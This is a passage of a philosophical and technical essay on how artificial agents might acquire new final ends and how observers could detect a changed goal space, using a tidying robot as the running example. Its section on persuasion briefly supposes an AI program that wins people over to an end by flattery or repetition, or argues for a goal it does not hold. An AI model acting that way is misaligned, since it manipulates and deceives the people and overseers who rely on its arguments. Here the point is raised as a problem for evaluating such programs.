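An agent can evaluate a final end, and once it has adopted that end, it also uses it to evaluate other things. An agent whose final end is a tidy room will judge its plans, sub-goals and results by how tidy they leave the room.

Suppose the robot from section 2 has this end. Its E scores a goal 1 if achieving it would leave more objects put away than before, and 0 otherwise. All six of its original goals score 1 when the objects start on the floor. The robot then acquires the vocabulary and the achievement test for "keep the ball moving for a minute". Achieving this goal would put nothing away, so the goal scores 0.

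"Take the cup out of the drawer and drop it" would also score 0, but because dropping the cup is bad by the standard of tidiness, whereas keeping the ball moving has little to do with tidiness. Wiggins's framework cannot record this difference, because E, like R, gives each concept only a single score. An agent that uses such a scale will treat a goal that its standards don't cover just like one that is bad by those standards.

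Wiggins comes close to the problem when he considers new rules that only some people accept. For example, many composers kept to tonal harmony long after modernism arrived. He explains such cases by supposing that creators who start with the same constraint rules can have different evaluation rules, so they disagree about whether a change is an improvement. This leads him to ask how new ideas could change the evaluation rules, E, but he leaves the question open.

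### The dilemma

Suppose a retired accountant takes up church bell-ringing and comes to care about ringing well for its own sake. If she started for exercise and company, ringing began as a means to those ends. If she had always wanted to make music, ringing is a more specific version of that goal. If ringing had no connection with anything she cared about, taking it up looks like a whim.

The same difficulty arises for any agent that considers adopting a new final end. If the end scores well under the agent's present standards, this is presumably because it promotes or realises something the agent already values, which makes it an instrumental goal or a specification of an old end. If it does not score well, the agent has no more reason to adopt it than any other end that its standards don't recognise, so adopting it looks arbitrary. An agent therefore seems unable to reach a really new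 final end by reasoning, although its ends could still change in other ways, for example if an engineer rewrote them.

This dilemma is about E, whereas transformational novelty is a change in R, which can happen without a change in E. A robot whose goal space expanded to include motion might keep the ball moving only to entertain a cat that would otherwise knock the cups over. The goal would be transformational, because the old rules excluded it, but the robot would still have the same final end.

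The idea that reasoning does not extend to ends is at least as old as Aristotle, who writes in *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means". His example is a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to cure the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* still treats it as an open question whether the norms of practical reasoning help people reflect critically on their ends or are purely instrumental.

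Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, explains why final ends are a special problem. People can choose some ends because they serve further ends, and others because pursuing them is part of pursuing a further end. The bell-ringer might go to practice to ring well on Sunday, and one can criticise her choice by asking whether practice helps. But such a chain of justifications has to stop at a final end, which nobody can justify in the same way.

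### Weighing ends and making them specific

*Deliberation is of Ends* (Kolnai, 1962) contradicts Aristotle's view that we deliberate only about means. Aristotle's own example of a doctor gives Kolnai some support. A doctor may never ask whether to cure patients in general, but often has to choose between a treatment that might prolong a patient's life and one that would relieve pain. Comparing the treatments' effects will not settle the choice, because the doctor also has to decide how much each effect matters. Most means interfere with some other end, so people who think they are only choosing means are often weighing ends too.

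To deliberate in this way, an agent would need several ends and some freedom over how to trade them off. Suppose the robot values tidiness and quiet, and scores each plan as

score = w × tidiness + (1 − w) × quiet

If an engineer has fixed w, the robot only has to do the arithmetic. If the robot can choose w, it can decide which end matters more in a given situation. But every value of w between 0 and 1 was available from the start, and none gives any weight to motion. Weighing ends can greatly change an agent's behaviour without giving it a new end, so showing that we deliberate about ends in this sense does not solve the dilemma.

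The philosopher Henry Richardson's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), argues that people can rationally establish, specify and reconcile their ends, including their final ends, which he calls ultimate ends. People often need to make an end more concrete before they can act on it, and they can defend one way of doing so by showing that it fits their other ends better than another would.

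For example, the accountant may want to make music, but she also wants company and lives in a flat with thin walls. Drumming at home would fit badly with her other ends, while bell-ringing would fit well. Her reason for choosing bell-ringing comes from how all her ends fit together, since no single end would have been enough to pick it out. Richardson's approach thus challenges the assumption that an agent's standards can favour a new end only by treating it as a means.

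Ringing began as a specification of making music, and a critic could say that it is still only that, which puts it on the first side of the dilemma. But the ringer may later lose interest in other music and go on ringing. Ringing would then be an end that no longer depends on the one it came from. Specification can therefore lead to a new final end, though it is not enough on its own.

Making an end more specific can also change the goal space. Suppose the robot wants to keep the room tidy and to leave a child's toys within reach. These ends conflict whenever it puts the ball in the drawer. It could reconcile them by adopting the more specific end of tidying the room once the child is asleep. If the robot previously could not represent whether the child was asleep, it could not have formed this goal, so the novelty would be transformational.

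To reason as Richardson proposes, the robot would need a list of its ends that it could read and rewrite, a record of which ends serve or conflict with which others, and a measure of how well they fit together. The measure is the hardest of these to design. An agent could make its ends perfectly consistent by deleting all but one, so the measure would have to penalise the loss of an end. How heavily to penalise it is a question of value, and several quite different sets of ends might fit together equally well. The measure would also be a fixed standard that the agent used to revise its other standards, so the designer's choice of measure would affect which ends the agent kept.

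Richardson (2012), in *Ends in deliberation*, discusses what he calls the "scope obstacle", the objection that ends lie beyond the scope of deliberation. One version depends on what deliberation and ends are, and another concerns motivation. The motivational version clearly applies to artificial agents. A robot could conclude that a new end fits well with its others and add a sentence stating it to its list of ends, but this would make no difference unless the sentence affected how the robot chose its actions.

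In a later chapter, Richardson considers the more practical doubt that people do not bother to deliberate about an ultimate end and that philosophers invented the notion. He replies with examples of such deliberation. The doubt is weaker for an artificial agent whose engineers gave it a single overall objective, since someone can point to that objective in the code, although the agent itself may not be able to examine it.

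People who accept Richardson's examples may still disagree about whether the deliberation in them is rational. In *Practical reasoning*, Richardson (2012) concedes that he and his opponents share no core concept of rationality. Anyone who defines rationality as choosing effective means to given ends will conclude, from that definition alone, that nobody can rationally adopt a new final end.

### Acquiring an end because one needs one

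Schmidtz answers the dilemma with what he calls maieutic ends, from the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. The accountant may have retired wanting something to care about and devote herself to. Acquiring a final end would satisfy this wish, while exercise or company would not.

Her reason for choosing the goal then differs from her reasons for pursuing it. She chose ringing because she needed something to care about, but she practises a difficult sequence because she wants to ring it well. Her old standards favoured acquiring a goal of this kind, even though they included no standard for good ringing.

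She can satisfy her maieutic end only by coming to care about something for its own sake, so ringing has to be more than a means to it. If she only ever treated ringing as a way of filling her life with purpose, her wish would remain unsatisfied.

An agent following this route would need a standing end of having ends, and a way for an acquired end to become independent of the reason for acquiring it. Autotelic agents have something like the standing end, since their designers built them to generate and pursue goals. The independence is harder to find. As section 1 mentioned, some agents favour the goals on which their competence is changing fastest. Such an agent might practise keeping the ball moving, then drop the goal once it had nothing more to learn, which would suggest that it had pursued the goal for the sake of learning. An agent that had acquired a final end would sometimes keep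 the ball moving after mastering the skill, even if it could learn more by doing something else.

Schmidtz's answer also leaves open which end to acquire. Bell-ringing, gardening and collecting bus tickets could all give a retired person something to care about. Richardson's test of fit may rule some of them out, and she may have to pick among the rest without a further reason. This arbitrariness is much less worrying than the kind in the dilemma, because she has a reason to acquire some end and a reason to prefer the ones that fit her life. Similarly, someone may have good reasons for buying a house but none for choosing between two that suit them equally well.

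The origin of the maieutic end itself remains unexplained. In an artificial agent, it would probably come from the designer, who would have decided that the agent should acquire ends but not which ones. The agent would also have to be able to represent a new end before it could acquire it. The robot could badly need something to pursue and still have only its six original goals to choose from.

### Values that are hard to judge in advance

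L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that people cannot evaluate properly until they have made them. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what they care about. Having a first child may do both. The standard way to decide is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that prospective parents cannot do this by imagining what parenthood would be like for them, because they do not yet know, and their preferences may change when they find out.

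Suppose the robot could take up playing with the ball, but doing so would change its standards. It might then score the two ways of life as follows.

| Standards used to judge | Continue tidying | Take up play |
|---|---|---|
| Those it has now | 10 | 4 |
| Those it would have after taking up play | 2 | 9 |

Under each set of standards, the life that goes with it scores higher. Averaging the scores would assume that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other, and neither set of standards can establish that.

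Paul suggests that people can make such choices partly by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. To reason like this, an agent would need to represent its own standards as changeable and to value finding out how they would change. Curiosity about the world is not enough. For example, the recipe program that Grace and Maher describe looks for surprising dishes, but it does not try to find out what it would be like to judge dishes differently.

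The wish for discovery gives the robot a reason to try playing with the ball, but not to continue, because the wish is satisfied once the robot has found out what play is like. Any reason to continue would have to come from its new standards. But an agent's approval of an end it has already acquired is weak evidence that the end is worth having. An engineer could write an end that gave the highest possible score to any agent that held it, and every agent that acquired it would be glad to have done so. People also come to endorse bad habits. An agent that relied only on later approval would therefore have no protection against such ends.

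In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people can pursue values they only partly grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music more than she does. The student has some sense that the music is worth caring about, but she knows that her reasons for taking the class are inadequate and expects the class to help her understand better ones. Callard calls the student's initial reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a fuller grasp of the value.

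Callard discusses a similar dilemma about whether people can create themselves. If a person's new values follow from the old ones, the person has created nothing new, and if they don't, the change does not seem to be the person's own doing. She answers that the new values justify the efforts to acquire them, rather than the old values justifying the new. The music student's early efforts are justified by the value she is coming to understand, whether or not they meet the standards she is trying to outgrow.

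To aspire in this sense, an agent would need a rough version of the new standard, a record that this version was unreliable, and a way to correct it that did not depend on the old standards. The robot might begin with a test that counts the ball as moving if its position changes every second. It might then find that a ball trembling against a wall passes, and change the test to require that the ball travel some distance.

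However, it is hard to say why the second test is better. If a teacher corrects the robot, the robot is learning an end that the teacher already has, much as IMAGINE learned its words from its social partner. If nobody corrects it, there may be no difference between improving the test and merely changing it. Callard's student does not face this problem, because other people understood and valued the music before she did. Callard's account therefore works best for ends that are new to an agent but familiar to others. This covers much of what matters here, since an end is new under the definition in section 1 if it is new to the agent. But an agent that invented an end nobody had held would have no experienced community to learn from.

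### Why evaluation is hard for machines

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden expected machines to find it harder to evaluate new ideas than to generate them. People struggle to say what they like about a Bach fugue, and struggle more with an unfamiliar kind of music. Explaining why they use the standards they do may be harder still. She thought programmers would need to express such values clearly enough to program them. Transformation adds to the problem because things in the new space need at least partly different standards from those that suited the old one.

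One of Boden's examples is AM, a program that generated mathematical concepts. It had rules for recognising interesting ideas, but by human standards its judgements were often wrong, and it produced many more useless ideas than powerful ones. Other programs left the evaluation to people. Boden describes a graphics program by Karl Sims that shows a person twelve images at a time. The person picks one or two, and the program makes the next twelve by mutating the code that drew the chosen images. Sims did not automate the selection because he did not know which visual properties to favour.

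Sims's program can put one whole image-drawing program inside another, so a picture may look nothing like its parents. People who tried to steer it towards particular colours or shapes found that unwanted features kept appearing. William Latham, a sculptor who used a similar method, allowed only small changes, such as altering a number in the code. His program produced forms that he said he could not have imagined, but they remained recognisably in his style. This restriction made the program less able to transform its images, but it meant that Latham could still use his own taste to judge the results.

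Machine learning has since made part of Boden's problem easier. Programmers no longer have to write down every value, because a program can learn to predict people's judgements from examples. Davidson and colleagues did something like this when they trained their game generator's fitness function to score real human games above damaged ones. However, a standard learned from past examples is likely to favour things that resemble them. It can help an agent apply standards that people hold but have never stated, but it gives little guidance about a goal that has no examples.

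In 1998, Boden knew of one partial exception, artificial co-evolution, in which the standard of fitness evolves along with the species. Simulated prey fast enough to escape today's predators may be too slow to escape the next generation, so what counts as a good design changes without anyone rewriting it. But the prey must still avoid being eaten, and the standard for a good design changes to serve this more general standard, which stays the same. The design therefore remains on the first side of the dilemma.

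### Conditions for changing one's own standards

Two years after Wiggins left changes in E to future work, Kyle Jennings, a researcher at Berkeley, proposed a way for a system to develop its own standards in *Developing Creativity* (2008). He argued that greater creativity differs from lesser creativity in the choice of problems, not in how they are solved. He thought critics would keep regarding creative software as an extension of its programmer until the software could change the standards it applied. He called this ability creative autonomy and gave three conditions for it.

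- Autonomous evaluation: the system can judge how much it likes a creation without asking anyone else at the time.
- Autonomous change: the system starts and guides changes to its standards without anyone telling it explicitly when or how to do so.
- Non-randomness: its judgements and its changes of standard are not purely random.

A system can learn from others and still meet all three conditions, as long as it does not depend on them to tell it when to change its standards or whether the new ones are acceptable. It may also use some randomness, for instance by trying small random changes to its standards.

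The systems in sections 3 and 4 mostly fail the condition of autonomous change. The Goal Program Generator can score a game on its own, but its weights stay the same throughout the search. DeLeNoX does change its measure of difference, but on a schedule its engineers set.

Jennings adapts Wiggins's notation to describe a society of critics, some of whom also create things. Each creator i keeps separate records of its own standards and those of the others:

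Eᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ., Eᵢ₁, …, Eᵢᵢ, …, Eᵢₙ⟩

Here Eᵢ. is what i knows about the tastes of a typical critic, Eᵢ₁ is what it knows about critic 1, and Eᵢᵢ holds its own standards. He considers the hardest case, in which Eᵢᵢ starts empty. The creator must then form its opinions from what it knows about other critics, giving more weight to those it likes. He also has each evaluation return a confidence level with its score. This would help the robot with the problem of the two zeros, since it could be confident that dropping the cup was bad but have very little confidence in its score for keeping the ball moving.

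A creator that only copied and combined other critics' standards would never meet the condition of autonomous change. Jennings suggests three processes, all based on human psychology, that could put something into Eᵢᵢ.

The most detailed example involves pride. The creator remembers its past successes and must keep their average score from falling too far. Suppose it remembers three works that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the average is 0.8. It values the best of them only because a mentor praised it. The mentor then criticises a very similar work, and when the creator updates its record of the mentor's taste, its best work drops to 0.3 and the average to 0.6. If the creator can only tolerate an average of at least 0.7, it has to raise that work's score to at least 0.6. It can do this by adding to Eᵢᵢ a standard of its own under which the work is good. It cannot pretend that the mentor still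 likes the work, because it must also keep an accurate record of the mentor's views.

Another process starts when someone asks the creator to explain its taste. Its real reasons may be a mix of other critics' preferences that it cannot put into words, so it makes up a simpler explanation. If it stores that explanation as one of its own standards, its later judgements will begin to differ from the ones it copied. The remaining process takes over once the creator has some standards of its own. It adjusts them to stay fairly close to those of critics it admires, and since those critics disagree, it must experiment to find a balance.

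Jennings does not think these processes would produce autonomy with a single critic, because the critic could keep criticising and praising until the creator adopted the standards the critic wanted. He expects that if there were many critics, each would find it much harder to steer the result. He also expects that creators who pay attention to one another would form unpredictable clusters of similar styles. He built no such system, and says this claim needs a lot of empirical work.

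Even if the proposal worked, it would not fully resolve the dilemma. The creator that protects its pride adopts a new standard to serve an old need. As with a maieutic end, the content of the new standard may have nothing to do with that need. However, avoiding the pain of admitting it was wrong is a poor reason for the creator to value something. Jennings's conditions rule out standards that a system picks at random or takes over from a programmer, but they do not require a good reason for the change. A creator could therefore be fully autonomous in his sense and still be rationalising.

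Later proposals have not closed this gap. In Luke and Cronin's model, agents can pass on their aesthetics, but an agent that receives a new standard still needs a way to decide whether to keep it. The agent that Colin and colleagues describe changes its standards only to solve a problem that stays fixed.

### A program that could change our minds

Boden ends her 1998 article by saying that the ultimate vindication of creative AI would be a program that generated ideas we at first found puzzling or even repellent, and could then persuade us that they were valuable. She thought this was a very long way off.

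Persuasion of this kind does not always require a change of values. People reviled Ignaz Semmelweis, whom Boden mentions in her 2009 article, for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. His critics presumably wanted their patients to survive, so evidence about deaths could have won them over without changing what they cared about. Vincent van Gogh, by contrast, who sold only one painting in his lifetime, could not show viewers that his pictures were better by standards they already accepted. They had to learn to look at paintings differently before they could see why his were good.

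A program that proposed a new means to an old end could rely on evidence, as Semmelweis could. A program that proposed a new final end would be in a position closer to van Gogh's. It could show us how the end fits with things we already value, as in Richardson's account, or give us enough experience of pursuing it to see the point, as a good music teacher does. But it might also win us over by flattery or repetition, and we would approve of the end afterwards whichever method it used. To decide whether the program had shown us something valuable, we would need to know how it had changed our minds, and whether the same method would have worked as well for a worthless end.

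The program might also argue convincingly for a goal it did not hold. It could be skilled enough at argument to write a good defence of keeping the ball moving while acting only to keep the room tidy.

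## What observable signature would show that a goal space had changed?

An agent may argue well for a new goal without holding it, so an observer has to judge by what the agent does. But an agent that starts to pursue an unfamiliar goal may have found one that its constraint rules (R) always allowed, changed the way it searches (T), or changed R itself. Wiggins warns that these events are "probably often indistinguishable" from outside.

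Espírito Santo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story about a record shop. A client teaches the shop assistant what "grey music" is by naming songs, and he keeps revising his idea of the genre. If the genre is infinite, she can never be certain that he has it exactly right, however many songs he suggests in return, because slightly different rules could have led him to the same suggestions. The researchers call this the "evaluator conundrum". An observer of an agent's goals has a similar problem, since any finite list of goals fits many different goal spaces.

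Behaviour therefore cannot prove that a goal space has changed, but it can make a change much more or less likely. A signature would be an observable pattern that transformational novelty produces and the other two kinds do not. No single pattern quite manages this, but five signs together come closer, because different cases fool them:

- The rules that the observer recorded beforehand cannot express the new goal.
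- The goal opens up a family of further goals.
- The agent describes or ranks its old goals anew.
- The agent keeps pursuing the goal at a cost to its earlier ones.
- The goal still appears when the observer removes the likely outside sources.

The formal proposals that help define these signs mostly concern evolving populations, scientific theories and works of art, so applying them to goals extends their scope.

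### A goal that the old rules cannot express

Before any new goal appears, an observer records the agent's vocabulary, its grammar and the features its achievement tests can use. A later goal is a sign that the goal space has changed if no goal these rules can express would succeed and fail in exactly the same situations.

The robot from section 2 has six goals of the form "put X in Y". The goal "keep the ball moving for a minute" would be a sign that its goal space had changed, because the robot's rules contain nothing about motion. "Put the cup in the drawer" would not be a sign, even if the robot had never tried it, because it fits that form.

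Researchers in artificial life, who build life-like systems such as evolving populations of programs, judge novelty in a similar way. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) argue in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* that novelty only makes sense relative to a model of the system in which it appears. They call the set of concepts used to build that model the "meta-model". Novelty within the model is variation, novelty that changes the model is innovation, and novelty that changes the meta-model is emergence.

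Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019) adopts the same three classes but calls them exploratory, expansive and transformational. His examples include simulated creatures, for which limbs of a new length would be an exploratory novelty, legged movement among creatures that had only slithered might be expansive, and flight might be transformational.

The table applies both schemes to the robot, assuming that its meta-model contains objects, places and positions at a single moment.

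| The robot's new goal | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Terms used in section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup in the drawer | Variation | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Put the cup in the sink | Innovation | Expansive | Transformational, but shallow |
| Keep the ball moving for a minute | Emergence | Transformational | Transformational, and deeper |

Taylor says that his terms fit closely with Boden's exploratory, combinational and transformational creativity. This seems to pair "expansive" with "combinational". Under the definitions in section 1, however, an expansive novelty already involves a rule change. His expansive and transformational classes differ in how deep the change is.

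The two schemes also compare novelties with different versions of the model. Banzhaf and colleagues use the current model, which the observer updates after every change, so once the robot had pursued one goal about motion, a second would no longer count as emergence. Taylor always uses the initial model, so later novelties of the same kind keep the same label. His choice suits a test of goals better because the observer needs to collect several goals that the original rules excluded.

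This sign is unreliable when the observer's record is incomplete. Suppose the robot's software always accepted goals about motion but its T never generated any, and the observer worked out the rules by watching it put things away for a month. If a change to T then sends the robot after the ball, the observer will wrongly conclude that R has changed. Banzhaf and colleagues make the same point about biology, where the evolution of a new species falls outside a model of the earlier system but not outside a model that already described the later one.

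In Taylor's mechanical version, two cogwheels turn each other, and someone adds a part that makes a rod strike a metal sheet at regular intervals. He counts the sound as a transformational novelty only if the observer's model did not already include such sounds. He accepts that such a novelty may reveal a deficiency in the observer's model without any change in what the system can actually do.

An observer can sometimes get a better record of an artificial agent's goal space from its design than from its behavior. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish an engineering model, which specifies what a program should do, from a scientific model, which an observer builds by watching it run. The goal format and achievement tests in a robot's source code are a much safer record than a month of notes on what it did.

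One of the two kinds of model can also change without the other. Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Endedness*, give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a program in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and interacts with its neighbours. The program's rules stay the same, but people who watch it run start to describe it in terms of "gliders" and other larger structures, which the engineering model does not contain. An observer might similarly credit the robot with a goal, such as making symmetrical arrangements, that appears nowhere in its machinery.

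This sign may never appear for an agent whose language can express any computable goal. The observer can still ask how long a description the new goals need.

### One odd goal or a new family

A new rule usually makes more than one goal possible, so one sign of a changed goal space is that the agent goes on to pursue further goals that share the element the old rules lacked. Taylor treats something similar as a defining feature of expansive and transformational novelties, which he calls "door-opening" because they make further possibilities available.

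An observer can test for a family of goals by looking for the shortest complete description of what the agent has pursued. The observer measures the description's length in bits. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so eight bits can pick out one of 256 options. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose the robot has pursued 20 goals about motion, with different objects and durations. The observer could keep the old rules and list the 20 goals as exceptions. Each exception has to spell out a whole goal, at a cost of 30 bits, so the list costs 600 bits. Alternatively, the observer could add one new term, "keep X moving for time t", which costs 40 bits to define. It then takes only eight bits to specify the object and duration for each goal, so the total is 40 + (20 × 8) = 200 bits. For n new goals, the costs are

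Exceptions: 30n bits

New term: 40 + 8n bits

| Number of new goals | Cost as exceptions | Cost with the new term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 48 |
| 2 | 60 | 56 |
| 3 | 90 | 64 |
| 20 | 600 | 200 |

A single odd goal takes fewer bits to describe as an exception, so it is no evidence of a new rule. With two odd goals, using the new term saves four bits, but that saving would disappear if the term took 45 bits to define rather than 40. With 20 goals the result is much more secure, because the list of exceptions would be shorter only if the term took more than 440 bits to define.

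The observer should set the penalty for each term before seeing the new goals. Afterwards, it is easy to invent a term that covers whatever the agent did and give it a low penalty.

This calculation handles noise well. If a faulty memory chip gave the robot 20 unrelated goals, any term covering them all would probably be about as long as the list. The calculation also handles a change of T if the record is complete. The three drawer goals need no exceptions, since the old rules already describe them.

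This sign can also mislead when the record is incomplete. An observer who had seen only the three box goals might leave the drawer out of the record. When the robot began to use the drawer, the three new goals would look like a family, and a new term would save 26 bits with the same code lengths as before. The calculation can show that the observer's description needed a new term, but not that the robot's machinery did.

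The agent's use of the term is some evidence about its machinery. Banzhaf and colleagues doubt that a program like the Game of Life can keep producing major novelties, because its fixed code cannot use the structures that observers find in it. They describe several steps towards a program that could. People may notice a new structure from outside, or programmers may anticipate it and write code to recognise it. A more capable program would recognise the structure itself and generate new code to use it. In 2016 they considered the later steps an open problem.

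The robot might similarly form the goal of keeping the ball moving until the cup is in the box. This goal combines the new term with an old goal, which would be hard to explain if the term existed only in the observer's notes.

A family can also take a long time to appear. Taylor repeats evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins's example of the first animal with a segmented body. Its abilities may have been unremarkable, but its descendants developed many new ways of moving. An observer who judged a new goal as soon as it appeared could miss this kind of change.

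### Old goals described anew

One sign that a goal space has changed is that the agent uses a new element to represent its earlier goals, or ranks them differently because of it. For example, suppose a robot at first counts "put the ball in the box" as achieved as soon as the ball goes in, and moves on even if the ball bounces out. Once it can represent duration, it may treat this goal as "keep the ball in the box for a minute" and go back if the ball bounces out. It may also leave this goal until last, because the ball cannot roll around while it is in the box.

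A shallow change may have no such effect. The robot can gain "and" or "sink" without treating its six original goals any differently. Not seeing the effect is therefore only weak evidence that R has stayed the same, but seeing it suggests that a fairly fundamental rule has changed.

Samuel Schapiro, Jonah Black and Lav Varshney, researchers at the University of Illinois, provide a way to estimate how far a change could spread. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, they represent a scientific field as a graph whose nodes are rules, with an arrow from each rule to any rule it depends on. Rules that depend on nothing else are axioms. The transformative potential of a rule v is the number of other rules that depend on it, directly or indirectly:

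Transformative potential of v = |depends(v)|

The robot's R would form a small graph. Its axiom is that a goal is a condition on the scene at a single moment. The rule that the condition concerns where things are depends on this axiom, and the rule that the condition has the form "X is in Y" depends on both. The lists of objects and places depend on all three.

| Rule | Number of rules that depend on it |
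|---|---|
| A goal is a condition on a single moment | 4 |
| The condition concerns where things are | 3 |
| The condition has the form "X is in Y" | 2 |
| X is the ball, the cup or the book | 0 |
| Y is the box or the drawer | 0 |

Adding the sink changes a rule that nothing else depends on, but allowing goals about motion over a minute changes the axiom, which could affect everything else. This quantifies Boden's idea that some rules are more fundamental than others.

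Schapiro and colleagues prove that the rule with the greatest potential is always an axiom. Any rule v that is not an axiom depends on some other rule u. Everything that depends on v also depends on u, and so does v itself, so u has more dependents than v, and v cannot have the greatest potential. The theorem follows almost directly from how they define potential. It does not imply that every axiom has more potential than every non-axiom, since an axiom on which nothing depends has a potential of zero.

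One of their historical examples resembles the sign closely. In Newton's physics, the momentum of an object is its mass times its velocity, p = mv. Relativity replaced the axiom that space and time are absolute, and the formula became

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At speeds far below c, the two formulas give almost the same answer. Physicists kept the concept of momentum but described it anew.

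Someone who already has graphs of the rules before and after a change can use the theory to grade it, but the theory cannot detect a change from behaviour alone. Schapiro and colleagues use it to explain why past discoveries were so transformative, without trying to reconstruct the steps that led to them. They think it may work best for formal subjects such as mathematics. They say a field's rules can make goals intelligible, along with laws, techniques and questions, but their historical examples all concern changes in theories.

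Ordinary changes of priority can also re-rank an agent's goals. If an engineer changes how much weight the robot gives to quiet, it will rank its goals differently without gaining any new term. An agent that favours the goals on which its competence is changing fastest will re-rank them constantly. A change in when the agent counts an old goal as achieved is therefore better evidence than a change in the order in which it pursues its goals.

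### Pursuing the goal at a cost

This sign is present if the agent repeatedly gives up success on its earlier goals for the new one and does not make up the loss later. If the robot takes 20 seconds to put an object away, a minute with the ball could mean three fewer objects put away. An observer would check whether the robot keeps accepting this loss.

The sign mainly helps show whether the new goal is a final end, because an agent has no reason to pursue a mere means at a net loss to the end it serves. But an agent can also make large sacrifices for a goal that its rules always allowed, so the sign alone is little evidence that R has changed.

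This test can mislead when a benefit is delayed. If the robot keeps the ball moving to entertain a cat, as in section 5, it may leave objects on the floor now to stop the cat making a bigger mess later. The observer can remove the cat and see whether the robot stops moving the ball. If the robot continues, it may be doing so because it is still learning, so the observer should keep watching after it has mastered the skill.

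A fault could also keep the ball moving and make things less tidy. To rule this out, the observer could wedge the ball under a chair or put it on a spinning turntable. A robot whose goal was to keep the ball moving would try to free it from the chair but could leave it alone on the turntable. A robot with a jammed motor would probably keep making the same movement in both cases.

These checks cover only the old ends that the observer knows about. If the robot's designers also gave it a general reward for unusual events, it might pursue motion for that reward and keep doing so after the cat was taken away.

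### Removing the outside sources

To test for the last sign, the observer restores a copy of the agent from before the goal appeared, removes the likely sources of the goal and runs the copy again. The sources could be a teacher's remark, a message from another agent, text in the training data or a hint in the instructions. The sign is present if the same goal, or another goal that the old rules excluded, still appears.

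Suppose another robot sent ours a term for motion. If a restored copy that never gets the message never pursues motion, the goal was probably copied from the other robot. If the restored copy develops a goal about motion after seeing the ball roll many times, its experience contributed to the goal, but nobody gave it the goal.

An observer can also remove too much of an agent's experience. Espírito Santo and colleagues prove that if an agent's rules depend only on which things it has experienced, and not on their order or repetition, the rules can change only when the agent meets something new. Cutting off all new experience would therefore guarantee that such an agent's goal space stayed the same. It is better to remove descriptions of the goal and leave the raw experience from which the agent might have formed it. Espírito Santo and colleagues find no such link between novelty and change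 for agents in general, since a stubborn agent, for example, may keep the same rules whatever it meets.

The observer needs many reruns, because a goal may appear or fail to appear by luck in any one of them. The observer also needs a comparison group of copies with the rule-changing mechanism turned off. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, make a similar comparison for creative results in a simple neural network, and report that the network needs learning to find creative outcomes more often than chance. For goals, the observer would test whether excluded goals appear more often when the agent can revise its rules.

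This sign is misleading if the goal came from a source that nobody thought of. An engineer may have left an unused achievement test for motion in the robot's software, or the robot's training data may have included a description of the goal. The more material an agent has learned from, the harder it is to be confident that every likely source is gone.

### What surprise can measure

An observer might hope to replace some of these checks with a single measure of novelty, a common one being the distance between a new thing and everything the observer has seen before. Grace and Maher report the criticism that this measure rates noise too highly, because random things tend to be unlike anything earlier.

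Bayesian surprise instead measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Grace and Maher credit Baldi and Itti (2010) with connecting this idea to the more familiar one of surprise as unlikelihood. If P(h) is the probability the observer gave to hypothesis h beforehand, and P(h | d) is its probability after observation d, one standard formula is

S = Σ P(h | d) × log₂[P(h | d) / P(h)]

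If the robot's arm shakes at random, its exact path is extremely unlikely. But an observer who already knows that the arm shakes will learn nothing from it, so S is close to 0. Suppose instead that the observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the robot has a term for motion, and its behaviour raises this to 50 per cent. Then

S = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits

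Bayesian surprise can separate noise from an informative event, but it does not show what kind of event occurred. The robot's first visit to the drawer could be just as surprising if it changed the observer's beliefs about T. To use the measure as evidence of transformation, the observer has to calculate it specifically for hypotheses about R.

The observer must also have thought of the right hypothesis in advance. If none of the hypotheses includes motion, the observer's beliefs can only move from one wrong hypothesis to another. Davidson and colleagues' method for inferring goals from people's shots has the same limitation, since it chooses from a list. Poor predictions of the agent's behaviour from every hypothesis would be a sign of this problem.

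Grace and Maher suggest that transformational creativity can be described as surprise, measured by how much a new artefact changes knowledge of its domain. This measure is too broad for goals, because the robot might learn a great deal from finding that the drawer is locked and still have the same six goals.

### What can pass for a changed goal space

The table lists the main false positives, how an observer could expose each one from outside, and what would remain uncertain.

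| False positive | Example | How to expose it from outside | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A memory fault sends the robot after the ball | Wait to see whether the goal lasts and leads to related goals | Little, if the observer can wait long enough |
| A changed search method | The robot starts to use the drawer | Give the goal to an earlier copy | Whether a copy that fails lacked the goal or just could not take the request |
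| A goal copied from data or a prompt | Another robot sends the term for motion | Run earlier copies without the source | Sources that nobody listed |
| An incomplete model of the space | The software always accepted goals about motion | Give the goal to an earlier copy | The same as for a changed search method |
| An unfamiliar means to an old end | The robot moves the ball to entertain the cat | Arrange things so that the means no longer serves the end | Old ends that nobody listed |

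The copied goal differs from the rest because the other robot's message may really have expanded the goal space. Crediting the change to the robot that copied the goal would be a mistake. Checking for outside sources therefore mainly helps establish where the change came from.

Weber and colleagues' network shows how dramatic a change in search method can look. Each node has one of two values, and the network settles into a stable pattern much as a ball rolls into a valley. In an ordinary network of this kind, the valleys stay where they are, so the final pattern depends heavily on the starting point. In Weber and colleagues' version, learning reshapes the landscape until only one valley is left and every starting point leads to it. The set of patterns the network can form stays the same throughout, but someone who saw only the final patterns might think it had acquired a new purpose.

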